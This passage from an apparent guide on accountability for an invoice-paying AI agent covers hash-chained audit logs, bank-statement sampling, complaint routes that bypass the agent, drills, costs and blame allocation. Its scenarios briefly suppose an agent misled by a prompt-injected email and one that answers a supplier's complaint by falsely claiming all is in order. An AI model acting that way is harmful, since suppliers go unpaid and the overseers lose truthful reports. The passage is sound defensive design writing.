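  "decision": "allowed, payment policy version 12",
  "sources": ["invoice 7802 (outside)", "order 5520 (inside)"],
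  "operation_key": "invoice-7802",
  "outcome": "paid, bank receipt 90311"
}
```

The empty `approved_by` field shows that Maya made the grant but never saw this payment, so nobody can later claim that she checked it. The policy version lets an investigator see which rules applied that morning, and the configuration number identifies the model, instructions and tools the agent was using. The log also needs entries for refused calls.

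Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their intent as well as their actions. The company can store the agent's explanation, but should keep it separate from Maya's request and treat it as an unverified claim, because a prompt injection may have misled the agent.

For the same reason, the gateway or the payments service should write the entry, in a place the agent can't edit. The company can make later changes visible by chaining the entries together. Each new entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

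```text
h1 = H(h0, entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

If someone alters entry 1, h1 and every later hash no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should store the latest one somewhere else each day. The chain reveals tampering with existing entries, but not actions that were never logged.

An auditor can find payments missing from the log by sampling the bank statement rather than the log. For example, they could pick ten payments at random and trace each one to a log entry, a grant, a person and an invoice. If one has no log entry, the agent or someone else has a route to the bank that the company doesn't know about.

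Logs also create risks. They shouldn't contain passwords or tokens, and they should refer to a supplier's email by its identifier instead of copying it, so that they don't become a second archive of personal data with looser access rules. Article 26's six-month minimum is too short for payments, because tax and accounting laws usually require companies to keep the underlying records for years.

### Contesting an action and repairing it

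People outside the company need a way to object that doesn't pass through the agent. Suppose the agent pays the wrong account and the real supplier complains to the shared mailbox. The agent could read the complaint, find the payment marked "paid", and reply that everything is in order. To prevent this, every email the agent sends could include an address that reaches a named person.

That person needs the power to freeze further payments, correct the supplier's record and pay what the company owes. They should also look for other cases with the same cause, since an agent that misread one supplier's invoices has probably misread others in the same way. If data has leaked, the company has to tell those affected, even if they haven't complained. NIST, NSA and CISA list coordination with affected parties as a practice, though with larger incidents in mind.

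Employees need the same opportunity. If an auditor blames Maya for a payment, she should be able to see the log entry and show that she never approved the payment.

A company can test all this by having someone outside accounts payable pose as a made-up supplier and report a missing payment. The company passes only if a person with the power to fix the problem answers within a preset time, the money reaches the right test account, and the agent's record of the supplier is correct afterwards.

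For individuals, some of this is a legal duty. The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and the AI Act gives them a right to an explanation of the role an Annex III system played in some decisions that seriously affect them. A supplier that is a company gets its right to object mostly from its contract, so Maya's company may want to write a contact and a deadline into its terms.

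### Objections

These controls cost money. If two of the day's 12 payments fail to match and five emails need a look, Maya's review takes 14 minutes at two minutes per item, compared with the hour that 240 hasty approvals would take. The drills, logging and policy work cost more, and most of that cost comes before the agent has saved anyone any time. A company of 500 can probably afford this, but a company of five may not be able to. The smaller company could spend less by letting the agent read and draft while employees send emails and make payments by hand. It would give up part of the benefit but wouldn't need most of the controls.

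Delay is a weaker objection for invoices, because most suppliers allow weeks for payment, and a day's wait before changing bank details gives the real supplier time to object. It is a strong objection for work such as security, which Booth and colleagues include among their possible uses for agents, because an agent that is supposed to cut off an attacker can't wait for someone to wake up. There the company has to rely on the other requirements. It can let the agent disconnect a laptop for an hour, which is easy to reverse, and require a person's approval for anything longer or wider. If an action is both urgent and irreversible, no arrangement of approvals is satisfactory, and the company should think hard about whether to give an agent that tool.

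The most serious objection is that these requirements may give an organization someone to blame without giving that person real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human can absorb the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. Maya would be especially exposed to this because her name is on the grant, though she didn't choose the model and can't inspect it.

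A company can reduce this danger by giving responsibility for a result to the person with the power to change it. The head of accounts payable can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off, so whoever holds that job is responsible for how the agent is set up. Maya is responsible only for the requests she reviewed, and only if the prompt showed her what she needed and she had time to read it. If her manager judges her by how many invoices she clears per hour, every refusal counts against her, which discourages her from using her authority to refuse.

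Neither of them could have predicted how a rented model would respond to a cleverly written email, and the company chose to connect that model to its bank account. The company should therefore bear that part of the loss, and it shouldn't recover the money from Maya just because her name appears in the log.
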